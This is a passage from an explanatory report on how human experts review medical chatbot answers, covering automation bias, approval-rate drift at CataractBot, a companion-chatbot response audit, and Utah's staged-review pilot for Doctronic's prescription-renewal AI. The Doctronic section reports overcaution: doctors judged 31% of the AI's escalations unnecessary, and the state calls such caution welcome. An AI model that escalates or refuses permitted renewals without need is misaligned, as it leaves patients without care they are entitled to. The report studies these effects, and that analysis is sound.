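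Training may not be enough to keep experts from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive correct AI advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Those who received the flawed advice scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The study had no group that worked without AI, so some of this gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of flawed advice.

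Doctors reviewing CataractBot's output rejected 15.5% of the medical answers they judged. No one planted errors in the review queue, so this rate doesn't show how many wrong answers the doctors approved. If they had missed a third of the faulty answers, about 23% of the answers they judged would have been faulty.

Fatigue is a separate problem, although it can look the same in the log. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), teaching experts who helped build and evaluate a university chatbot reported fatigue with repetitive tasks. CataractBot's doctors didn't complain much, but their workload was light. One doctor estimated that reviewing an answer took 15 to 20 seconds. At that rate, reviewing all 1,797 answers would have taken at most about ten hours, spread over seven people and 24 weeks. The average delay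 of 160 minutes was almost entirely time spent waiting for a doctor to check their phone. These results can't show how carefully a doctor would read answers after already reviewing 300 that day.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as a chatbot improves. One of the pilot's doctors noticed that the answers were getting better and said, "I am mostly just saying yes." People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking for an object in cluttered images missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the images, but 30% when it was in 1% of them. Reading medical advice is a different task, but reviewers who find one error a week could have the same difficulty.

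Loss of skill takes longer to develop, and resting doesn't reverse it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after the doctors had begun using it for other patients. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also concerns spotting growths on a screen, and no comparable study has followed reviewers of chatbot answers over a period of months.

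The supervisors in Rajasthan, by contrast, received questions without a draft, so they had to find the answers themselves, and several learned from doing so. One asked a hospital doctor about eye donation before she replied. Review may therefore preserve skill better if experts regularly answer some questions from scratch.

### What might make review stronger

The most direct remedy is to plant test cases in the review queue. The operator writes wrong answers for fictional patients, mixes them with real answers, and makes sure only reviewers see them. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch lets the operator estimate how many real errors they miss. In the example at the start of this report, experts logged 40 errors both at launch and a year later. If planted cases had shown that they caught 80% of errors at launch and 50% a year later, the operator could have divided 40 by each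 rate and estimated that the true number of errors had risen from 50 to 80.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, as Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest. But 20 cases give only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The cases also need to resemble real mistakes, including omissions, because catching an absurd dose doesn't show that a reviewer would catch a subtler error. Biro and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can measure weak review, but it didn't test whether using them regularly improves review.

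A second reader helps most if the two readers judge separately. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same errors. CataractBot's second doctor was a substitute for the first, so normally only one doctor judged each answer. The senior surgeon reviewed corrections before they entered the documents, but in the pilot he approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and three users received it. In Rajasthan, two supervisors who were neighbours discussed questions and answered them on each other's phones. This may have improved their answers, but the software would have counted them as two independent votes. Requiring more readers can also prevent replies. The requirement for three matching answers left more than 90% of the unanswered questions without a reply.

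Operators can also limit how many answers each expert has to read. CataractBot now offers patients an answer that a doctor has already approved for a similar question and asks whether it helps. This saves the doctor work, but an answer approved for a healthy patient may be wrong for someone with diabetes who asks a similar question. Connecting the chatbot to the booking system would remove many logistical questions. Operators still have to plan for the busiest day of review, because 38% of CataractBot's logistical questions came on the day before surgery. None of these deployments tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they have fewer answers to read.

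With blind grading, the expert writes down what a good answer should contain before seeing the chatbot's. During preparations for ASHABot, two doctors read its answers and rated their completeness at 89% and 95% on average. When a language model compared other answers with ones that a doctor had written independently, the average score was 67%. This gap is consistent with people overlooking what a draft leaves out when they read it first. It is only suggestive, however, because the questions and graders differed and a doctor's own answer may include inessential details. Blind grading takes much longer than tapping "Yes", so it would suit a weekly sample better than every answer.

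### Safeguard or shifted responsibility

CataractBot's developers regard review as the answer to a language model's errors. They also included it because OpenAI's usage policy at the time prohibited tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional. The deployment gives their view some support. Doctors corrected about one medical answer in seven and filled gaps in the documents. An automated check would have struggled to supply information that the hospital had never written down. Patients could also ask questions they had been too embarrassed to raise in person.

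Critics can point out that the reviewer takes responsibility for a system she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a failure as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. CataractBot's doctors often didn't know whether a patient had diabetes, and a doctor who stepped in for a colleague might never have met the patient. Similarly, in the case of the woman on sertraline, a reviewer who didn't know about her ulcer would have had no reason to change the answer about ibuprofen.

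Responsibility also affected how experts replied. One doctor in the pilot said they had to be "very lawyer-like" because the written record might be used against them. When a relative asked whether an operation could safely wait until February, the doctor told her to come in for a check, although the patient had already had a full examination. This advice protected the doctor, but following it would have taken the family two or three hours. In Rajasthan, fear of blame led supervisors to say nothing.

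The critics are right when the operator counts approvals but never measures how many errors reviewers miss. The green tick then shows who approved an answer, but not how likely that reviewer was to notice a mistake. Review is a real safeguard when the expert has the patient's relevant history, enough time and the power to withhold an answer, and when the operator tests how many errors get through. If an operator knows its reviewers miss half of the errors planted as a test, it can't reasonably blame a doctor for missing a real one.

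## How to tell which part of the system has changed

If doctors approve more of a chatbot's answers than they did a year ago, the answers may be better, or the doctors may be reading them less closely. The approval rate also depends on what people ask and on who is still using the chatbot, so an operator can't tell from the rate alone which of these has changed.

### CataractBot's rising approval rate

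Experts' approval of CataractBot's answers rose by 19 percentage points between the first four weeks and the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to the hospital's growing set of documents, to which the senior surgeon added 205 expert answers. That is plausible because the share of "I don't know" replies fell, apparently by about 8 percentage points. But even if approved answers had replaced all the "I don't know" replies that disappeared, this would account for less than half of the rise.

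Patients may also have asked easier questions. Suppose experts approve 85% of medical answers and 69% of logistical ones, roughly the rates in the deployment. If half the questions are medical, they approve 77% of answers overall. If the share of medical questions rises to 80%, they approve about 82%, even though the chatbot is no better at answering either kind. Such a shift could easily happen at an eye hospital, where patients ask about their schedule mainly on the day before surgery and about aftercare for days afterwards.

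This can't be the whole explanation for CataractBot, because even a switch from only logistical to only medical questions would raise approval by only 15 or 16 points. Other differences between questions may have contributed. The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 26.74% of voice messages and 18.64% of questions in Indian languages, so approval would also rise if later patients typed in English more often.

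The approval rate can even rise because experts ignore more answers. Suppose coordinators judge 100 logistical answers and approve 69 of them, or 69%. If they ignore 20 of the 31 answers they would have rejected in a later, similar batch, they approve 69 out of 80, or 86%.

Finally, the experts may have become more lenient, or a stricter colleague may have been away. The doctors' advice differed, and the senior surgeon decided which corrections entered the documents, so part of any later rise in approval might only reflect answers that matched his preferences more closely.

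| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Better documents | Answers to the first month's questions with the old documents and with the new ones |
| Easier questions | Approval for each type of question, language and day relative to surgery |
| More lenient experts | Current experts' grades for answers from the first month |
| Different experts | Each expert's approval rate over time |
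| More ignored answers | The share of each type of answer that nobody judged |
| A new model version | Answers to the same questions from both versions |

The causes of the "I don't know" replies can also help show which part of the system has changed. Gaps in the documents caused 37.5% of these replies, and questions about a particular patient, such as her target blood sugar before surgery, caused 29.38%. Better documents should reduce the first kind but leave the second about as common. Sachdeva and colleagues report these shares only for the deployment as a whole.

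An operator can remove the effect of a changing question mix by applying each month's approval rates to the first month's mix. In the example above, that gives 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 69% = 77% in both months, so the apparent improvement disappears.

### An audit of companion chatbots

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same correction to study how chatbots respond to vulnerable people. It analysed about 47,000 messages and replies from Character.AI, Replika and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Only the GPT-4.1 conversations could show change over time. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had collected them for *How AI Companionship Develops* from 110 people who already used an AI companion and agreed to talk to the new chatbot once a week for four weeks.

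Chu and colleagues wanted to estimate the chatbot's "response policy", meaning the probability of each type of reply given what the user has just expressed. They did this in five steps:

1. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states: distress with an outside cause, distress from within, a request for help, a statement of belief, or none of these.
2. The same model sorted each reply into one of seven types. These included advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. Another type combined setting boundaries, pushing back and referring the user elsewhere.
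3. The researchers counted how often each combination of state and reply led to each state in the user's next message.
4. They searched for the reward scores that would best explain the chatbot's replies, with one score for each combination of state and reply. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour, whereas the inverse method starts with behaviour and works out rewards that fit it.
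5. They converted the scores into probabilities. The probability of reply *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *Q* is the reply's expected long-run value, including the states likely to follow it.

The scores describe the chatbot's behaviour but don't show what OpenAI trained the model to do. In common situations, counting replies predicted new conversations about as well as the more elaborate method, which helped mainly where data were sparse. Including the chatbot's previous reply improved predictions considerably, so the five states leave out some of what shapes a response.

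Chu and colleagues estimated the policy separately for each week and fitted a trend. The probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users expressed distress from within, and by about 6.5 points a week when the distress had an outside cause. For distress from within, the probability of a reply that set boundaries, pushed back or made a referral rose by nearly 4 points a week. Across all conversations, the growth in these replies was mostly in boundary-setting (55%) and referral (37%), although week 1 contained only 21 of them.

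They then checked whether the users had caused these changes:

- **The mix of user states.** It hardly changed. If the week made no difference at all, variation at least this large would still occur about 58% of the time.
- **The same mix every week.** With the mix held at its week-1 values, follow-up questions fell by 6.3 percentage points over the study, compared with 6.2 in the original data.
- **Differences between people.** A separate analysis allowed for the fact that some users receive more follow-up questions than others. The decline remained clear for distress with an outside cause, but for distress from within it was smaller and could have been chance.

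A second language model relabelled the conversations to check that the first model's labelling hadn't produced the result. Its labels also showed a steady rise in boundaries, pushback and referral.

These checks make it unlikely that a change in the mix of user states caused the decline in follow-up questions, but the users may have changed in other ways. They may have described their distress more fully by week 4, leaving the chatbot less to ask, and only 84 of the 110 participants took part in the final week. The chatbot's input also changed from the second session, when it began receiving each person's earlier conversations. It may already have had the answers to questions it would otherwise have asked, so the decline could reflect better memory as much as the "gradual disengagement" that Chu and colleagues describe. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the week-4 messages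 twice, with and without the earlier conversations.

### When disappointed users leave

Average trust can rise without anyone coming to trust the chatbot more. Suppose 100 people start using a health chatbot each month, and nobody changes their trust rating. Sixty of them rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and keep using it. The other 40 rate it at 3. Thirty of those leave after one month and the last ten after two.

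| Started in | Average in January | Average in February | Average in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.8 (100 users) | 5.6 (70 users) | 6.0 (60 users) |
| February | | 4.8 (100 users) | 5.6 (70 users) |
| March | | | 4.8 (100 users) |
| All users | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The average in the bottom row rises because of which users leave, not because trust is growing. When users are grouped by start date, each new group begins at 4.8, and its average rises only as people leave. The operator can confirm this by looking up the first ratings of the 60 January users who remain, which already averaged 6.0. If these users had started at 5 and moved to 6, their trust would have increased.

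People who stop answering surveys can differ from people who stop using the chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, heavier users of Character.AI were less likely to return for the second survey a year later. Among those who returned, heavier users were more likely to still be using chatbots. A survey could therefore include too few heavy users while the usage log contained more and more of them.

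The researchers tried to correct for participants who didn't return by using a Heckman selection model. They first estimated each participant's chance of returning from facts known at the start, such as well-being and the number of tasks completed on Prolific, the recruitment website. They then adjusted for that estimate when relating chatbot use to well-being. The correction can't remove differences that nobody recorded. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, so many probably dropped out for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

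An operator could make such a correction more reliable by sending extra survey reminders to a random group of users. The reminders would affect who replied but probably not how much anyone trusted the chatbot. The operator should also ask people why they stopped using the chatbot, because they may have recovered or received bad advice.

### When review hides the model's errors

An operator that stores only the answers patients receive has no record of what the model originally wrote. Suppose again that a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and reviewers correct 40 of them. After an update it gets 100 wrong, but the reviewers are more careful and correct 90. The stored answers contain ten errors both times, although the model now makes twice as many. Patients are no worse off yet, but they depend much more on the reviewers.

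Stored corrections can also distort later tests if an operator treats them as examples of the chatbot's work, because the model then gets credit for the reviewers' knowledge. The CataractBot study avoided this problem by analysing the original answers as well as the experts' edits.

### When a warning prevents the harm it predicted

Suppose a chatbot flags 100 heart patients as likely to need hospital care within a month, and 40 of them would need it if nobody stepped in. Nurses call all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 admissions. Only 10 patients go into hospital, so the warnings appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If the nurses later stop calling, the chatbot will seem to have become four times as accurate.

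Statisticians have studied this problem in algorithms that predict a patient's risk. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and clinicians who could respond by booking a follow-up appointment. When the algorithm became less accurate for all patients, a cumulative-sum chart that ignored these appointments detected the problem fastest, partly because the algorithm's warnings had looked less accurate ever since clinicians began acting on them. In other scenarios, the chart was among the slowest methods.

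One remedy is to assign follow-up appointments partly at random, with known probabilities, and use those probabilities to weight the outcomes. If a patient had a one-in-five chance of going without an appointment and did go without, her outcome counts five times, once for herself and once for each of four similar patients who had appointments. Random assignment sped up detection in only some of the simulations.

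Where it would be unethical, the hospital can estimate the probabilities from its records if they include everything that affected both the clinician's decision and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of going without an appointment. This condition is less likely to hold when the algorithm is accurate and clinicians follow it closely.

A simpler approach is to monitor only patients whom nobody treated, since no treatment altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* points out that these patients are mostly at low risk, so their overall error rate is misleading. Comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time can still work under either of two conditions:

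- Treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts.
- Unrecorded influences distort the comparison by the same amount throughout, so the distortion cancels out.

The same paper simulated clinicians with different levels of trust in the algorithm. Those who trusted it too much treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When risks changed mainly in that group, detection took much longer because there were few untreated patients whose outcomes could show that the predictions were now wrong. Trust made little difference when risks changed equally for low-risk and high-risk patients.

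These simulations concern algorithms that give one number for one outcome, and a chatbot's free-text advice is harder to score. But the same problem affects an operator that intervenes with dependent users. If a nurse calls everyone the classifier flags and most of them then use the chatbot less, the flags may look like false alarms. The operator should at least record who received a call. It could also send a mild intervention, such as a break reminder, to a random half of the flagged users and compare the two halves, but it could not withhold crisis help in this way.

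### The minimum record

An operator needs only a few extra entries beside each question and answer to test most of these explanations.

| What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's update and the operator's own changes |
| Prompt version, with the date of the documents | An edited instruction and a new model |
| Answer before review | The model's errors and the reviewers' errors |
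| Reviewer | A change in the answers and a change of staff |
| Time the reviewer spent | Careful and hurried approval |
| User's start date | Growing trust and the loss of disappointed users |
| A fixed set of old cases, regraded by current reviewers | Better answers and more lenient reviewers |

Recorded review time should start when the expert opens the answer, so that it excludes the wait beforehand. The operator can record a code instead of the reviewer's name, since experts who fear blame may stop responding. If a supplier doesn't disclose its model version, the operator can record the date instead.

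Regrading old cases works best if reviewers don't know which ones are old. Suppose approval has risen from 70% at launch to 85%. Current reviewers regrade a random sample of launch answers and approve 76% of them, which suggests that about 6 points of the rise come from more lenient grading. Weighting today's approval rate for each type of question by the launch mix gives 81%, so about 4 points come from easier questions. That leaves roughly 5 points for better answers. The split is approximate, because reviewers may have become more lenient about some types of question than others.

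To check whether the chatbot itself has changed, the operator can ask the current version the launch questions and have the same reviewers grade the old and new answers in random order. Because the questions and reviewers are the same, any difference in grades, apart from chance, comes from the chatbot. Reviewers should note when they reject an old answer only because medical guidance has changed.

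Even with a complete record, an operator can't separate the effects of two changes made on the same day. If it wants to replace the model and rewrite the prompt, it should make the changes a few weeks apart, or release one of them to a random half of users first.

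## How much review is enough, and when to restore it

Even when an operator can tell whether its chatbot has got worse or its reviewers have become stricter, it still has to decide how many answers experts should read. Checking every answer indefinitely is expensive, and stopping too early puts patients at risk. Staged review is a compromise in which experts first check every decision before it takes effect, then check every decision afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Each move to a later stage saves time but removes some protection, so the operator should decide in advance what evidence would justify the move and what would reverse it.

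The best-documented example is in Utah. Since around the start of 2026, a company called Doctronic has been testing an AI chatbot there that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. The software also checks a national database of prescriptions. If everything seems in order, the chatbot recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

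State law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals, but Utah agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against Doctronic for 12 months. A renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision, so it is easier to review than the free-text answers most health chatbots give.

### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

Press accounts of the stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company would check 10% of cases in the second stage. The terms signed in October 2025, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, match neither account.

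| Stage | Who is covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 is therefore the number of patients across all drugs, and the second stage covers every decision for 1,000 patients. The state can amend these terms in writing, but in April 2026 it still described random sampling as part of the third stage only.

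The signed agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients in total, whereas the press reported 250 prescriptions per drug class. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so the press version would require doctors to check at least 2,250 prescriptions. Under the signed terms, the first stage could end after doctors had seen 150 people on blood-pressure tablets and only two on a blood thinner.

The agreement also names what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but unlike Utah's later pilots, it sets no pass marks. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's app, which issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, needs at least 95% agreement and must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning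 a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should go straight to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report the percentages, shown below as counts per 100 requests.

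| The AI's decision | The doctor's judgement | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72) | Agreed | About 66 |
| | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | About 6 |
| Escalate to a doctor (28) | Agreed | About 19 |
| | Found the escalation overly cautious | About 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and found 31% of the escalations overly cautious. When the first doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

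That second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the cases where the first doctor had not approved the renewal. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals the first approved. If both doctors had been required to agree, the agreement rate could not have been higher than 91%.

The definition of agreement could decide whether a system passes. Doctronic's 91% would fall below the thresholds that Utah later set for Legion and Nolla, while its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. The operator and regulator therefore need to define agreement before they see the results.

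Some disagreement between doctors is normal too. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state now expects companies to publish this comparison, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. This comparison is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, as long as two doctors judge the same cases separately, including those that look easy.

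The main evidence for the pilot came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, whose employer wanted it to succeed. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the woman on sertraline asked to renew ibuprofen, which is on Doctronic's list, and again didn't mention her old stomach ulcer. The doctor could agree with the AI and both could be wrong, because neither would know about the ulcer.

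After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that cases where doctors and the AI disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to analyses that Doctronic supplied. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

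Fierce Healthcare and the slides report that the state has since started an independent review, but they give no findings. In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

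### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal needs a medical judgement about whether to adjust the dose, whether there are side effects or new interactions, and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, it warned, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals beforehand, and accused the state of letting AI or financial motives override patient safety. It supported exploring AI in medicine and offered to help the state do so safely.

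The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and refused to suspend the pilot. It wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot included many of their changes. To the clinical objection, it replied that the AI must check for side effects, interactions and continued effectiveness, and that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals, in person or remotely. The state considered the pilot safe because a doctor approved every renewal, and it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It denied any financial interest in the outcome and invited the Board to review the data and future proposals.

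The state's answer is convincing for the first stage, when a doctor can still stop a bad renewal. It is weaker for the later stages, when the patient may have taken the tablets for days before a doctor reviews the case, or no doctor reviews it at all. The power to cancel the pilot for missing its benchmarks is also hard to use predictably, because the agreement doesn't say what results would count as missing them.

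Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted part of the Board's clinical argument in a memo. It agreed that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly covers, and that neither a pharmacy record nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures that history. But it noted that doctors often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Requiring access to health records would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and ask those who decline both why.

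The memo also proposed tighter rules for some drugs:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from its list.
- Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and need current lab results.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

According to the memo, the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the last two proposals. The memo also proposes deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that says the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

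According to the state's slides, one drug has come off the list, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the number at two. HealthDay also reports that Nolla met with the Board before launching, and that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than that. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of error-free cases, which gives 3/250, or 1.2%.

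| Cases checked without a serious error | The true rate could still be as high as | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The rates in the table are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. But a rare error can still harm many people once a system is widely used. If one renewal in 2,000 contained a serious error, reviewers would have an 88% chance of finding none in 250 cases and a 54% chance of finding none in 1,250. At 100,000 renewals a year, that error would affect about 50 patients annually. Afu handles nearly 20 million consultations a day, so even a one-in-a-million error would affect about 20 people daily.

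The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. This is a realistic concern because the physicians who used AI drafts to answer simulated patient messages missed about two-thirds of the planted errors.

The limit is much weaker for any particular drug. If only five of the 250 patients take a blood thinner and all five renewals are fine, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%.

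None of this means the AI is worse than a doctor. Busy doctors also make mistakes when they approve a queue of refill requests, and according to the state's memo, precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. A regulator could reasonably accept a similar error rate from the AI, but someone would first have to measure the doctors' error rate.

### What should permit the next step

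A pass mark is reliable only if it is based on enough cases. Legion's first stage allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. A system whose decisions doctors agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. It would almost never pass the second stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000. The second stage is therefore a much better test, but patients receive those 1,000 decisions before a doctor has checked them. For high-risk drugs, it would be safer for doctors to check more cases in advance.

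Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight. A system could agree with doctors 99% of the time and still renew a dangerous prescription in some of the remaining cases. Nolla's rule on hard stops addresses this, but few real patients may need a hard stop. If ten of the app's first 100 patients should trigger one and the app catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. To test more of these cases, the company could add simulated patients who clearly shouldn't receive the drug, as an operator can plant errors to test its reviewers.

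Before doctors stop checking every case, the operator should also find out what happened to the patients. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a man who goes to hospital with a bleed might never tell the company that renewed his blood thinner. The operator could contact patients when their supply runs out or, with their consent, check hospital records. For 90-day renewals, this means waiting at least three months.

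The evidence applies only to the system that doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors considered some escalations overly cautious. The extra approvals would be borderline cases of the kind the AI had escalated, so the 91% doesn't cover them. But the state's AI office wrote that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

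Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs later. In comments reported by TechTarget, the Stanford health-law researcher Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the original received. One remedy is to start each new drug or looser rule at stage one while the rest of the system continues as before.

In the final stage, the number of cases that doctors check matters more than the percentage. A 5% sample is 1,000 cases when there are 20,000 renewals a month, but only ten when there are 200, which is almost useless for estimating an error rate. An operator should therefore set a minimum number of cases, with a separate minimum for high-risk drugs.

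### When to restore review

Utah can change or end Doctronic's agreement at any time, and pharmacists and patients can ask for a doctor to review any renewal. But the agreement sets no error rate or other fixed value at which the company must go back to an earlier stage. An operator could set intervention thresholds such as those below, which apply to the whole system rather than individual users. The values are invented, and clinicians would need to help choose the real ones.

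| Trigger | Example of a threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm | More review: experts again check every decision of the affected kind in advance |
| Severity | One error that caused serious harm or could easily have done so | Narrower scope: the chatbot stops handling that drug or topic the same day |
| Overdue reviews | More than 5% of reviews are over two days late | Narrower scope: the operator accepts fewer new cases until the reviewers catch up |
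| Supplier's update | The new model fails the fixed set of test questions | Return to the earlier version |
| Unexplained danger | A serious error whose cause nobody can find within a day | Suspension of the whole service |

The error-rate trigger needs evidence to accumulate, so some patients will receive wrong answers before it is met. A single serious error should trigger action, because waiting for a second risks harm to another patient. Overdue reviews belong in the table because checking afterwards protects patients only if it happens soon. If a doctor discovers a dangerous renewal three weeks late, the patient may have taken most of a 30-day supply.

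Even if an update passes the fixed test, doctors could check the new version's first few hundred decisions before they take effect. An operator can return to an earlier version only if it is still available, so an operator that rents its model should ask how long the supplier will keep old versions, and be ready to suspend the service if the answer is unsatisfactory.

Restoring full review also requires enough reviewers. Suppose a service handles 1,000 renewals a day and each takes three minutes to check. A 10% sample takes five hours of doctors' time a day, while full review takes 50. The operator would need about six more full-time doctors at short notice. If it can't find them, it has to turn patients away or leave decisions unchecked, so it should arrange the extra staff before it moves to sampling.

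Restoring review should be easier than removing it, because restoring it too late harms patients, while restoring it too early wastes some of the doctors' time. The operator might restore full review when agreement in a large sample falls below 96% and return to sampling only after several hundred new cases at 98% or more. The gap between the two thresholds would prevent it from switching back and forth over small chance variations.

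Suspending the service can also cause harm, because a patient who relies on it for blood-pressure tablets may run out before she can see a doctor. In Utah, a pharmacist can provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. When the operator suspends the service, it should tell patients about such options and give doctors a list of patients who will soon run out.

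### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't fix the share of decisions that people must check. Under Article 14, which mentions automation bias, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime.

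The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date generally applies to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU's medical-device rules already require monitoring after release. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents if the increases could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This is one of the few legal duties that resemble a system-wide trigger, because manufacturers must also specify beforehand how they will detect such increases. In Great Britain, stronger rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious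 incidents to the regulator, the MHRA.

Whether these device rules apply depends on what the maker intends the product to do. A chatbot sold to diagnose illness will usually count as a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot may not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, while states regulate who may practise medicine. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice. ABC News reports that some experts believe it now falls under the FDA's authority, and that the executives wouldn't say in an interview whether they had sought the agency's permission. In January 2026, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported. By July, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*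 (2026), the agency had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. But Utah's agreement does not waive federal law, so the FDA could still change its position.

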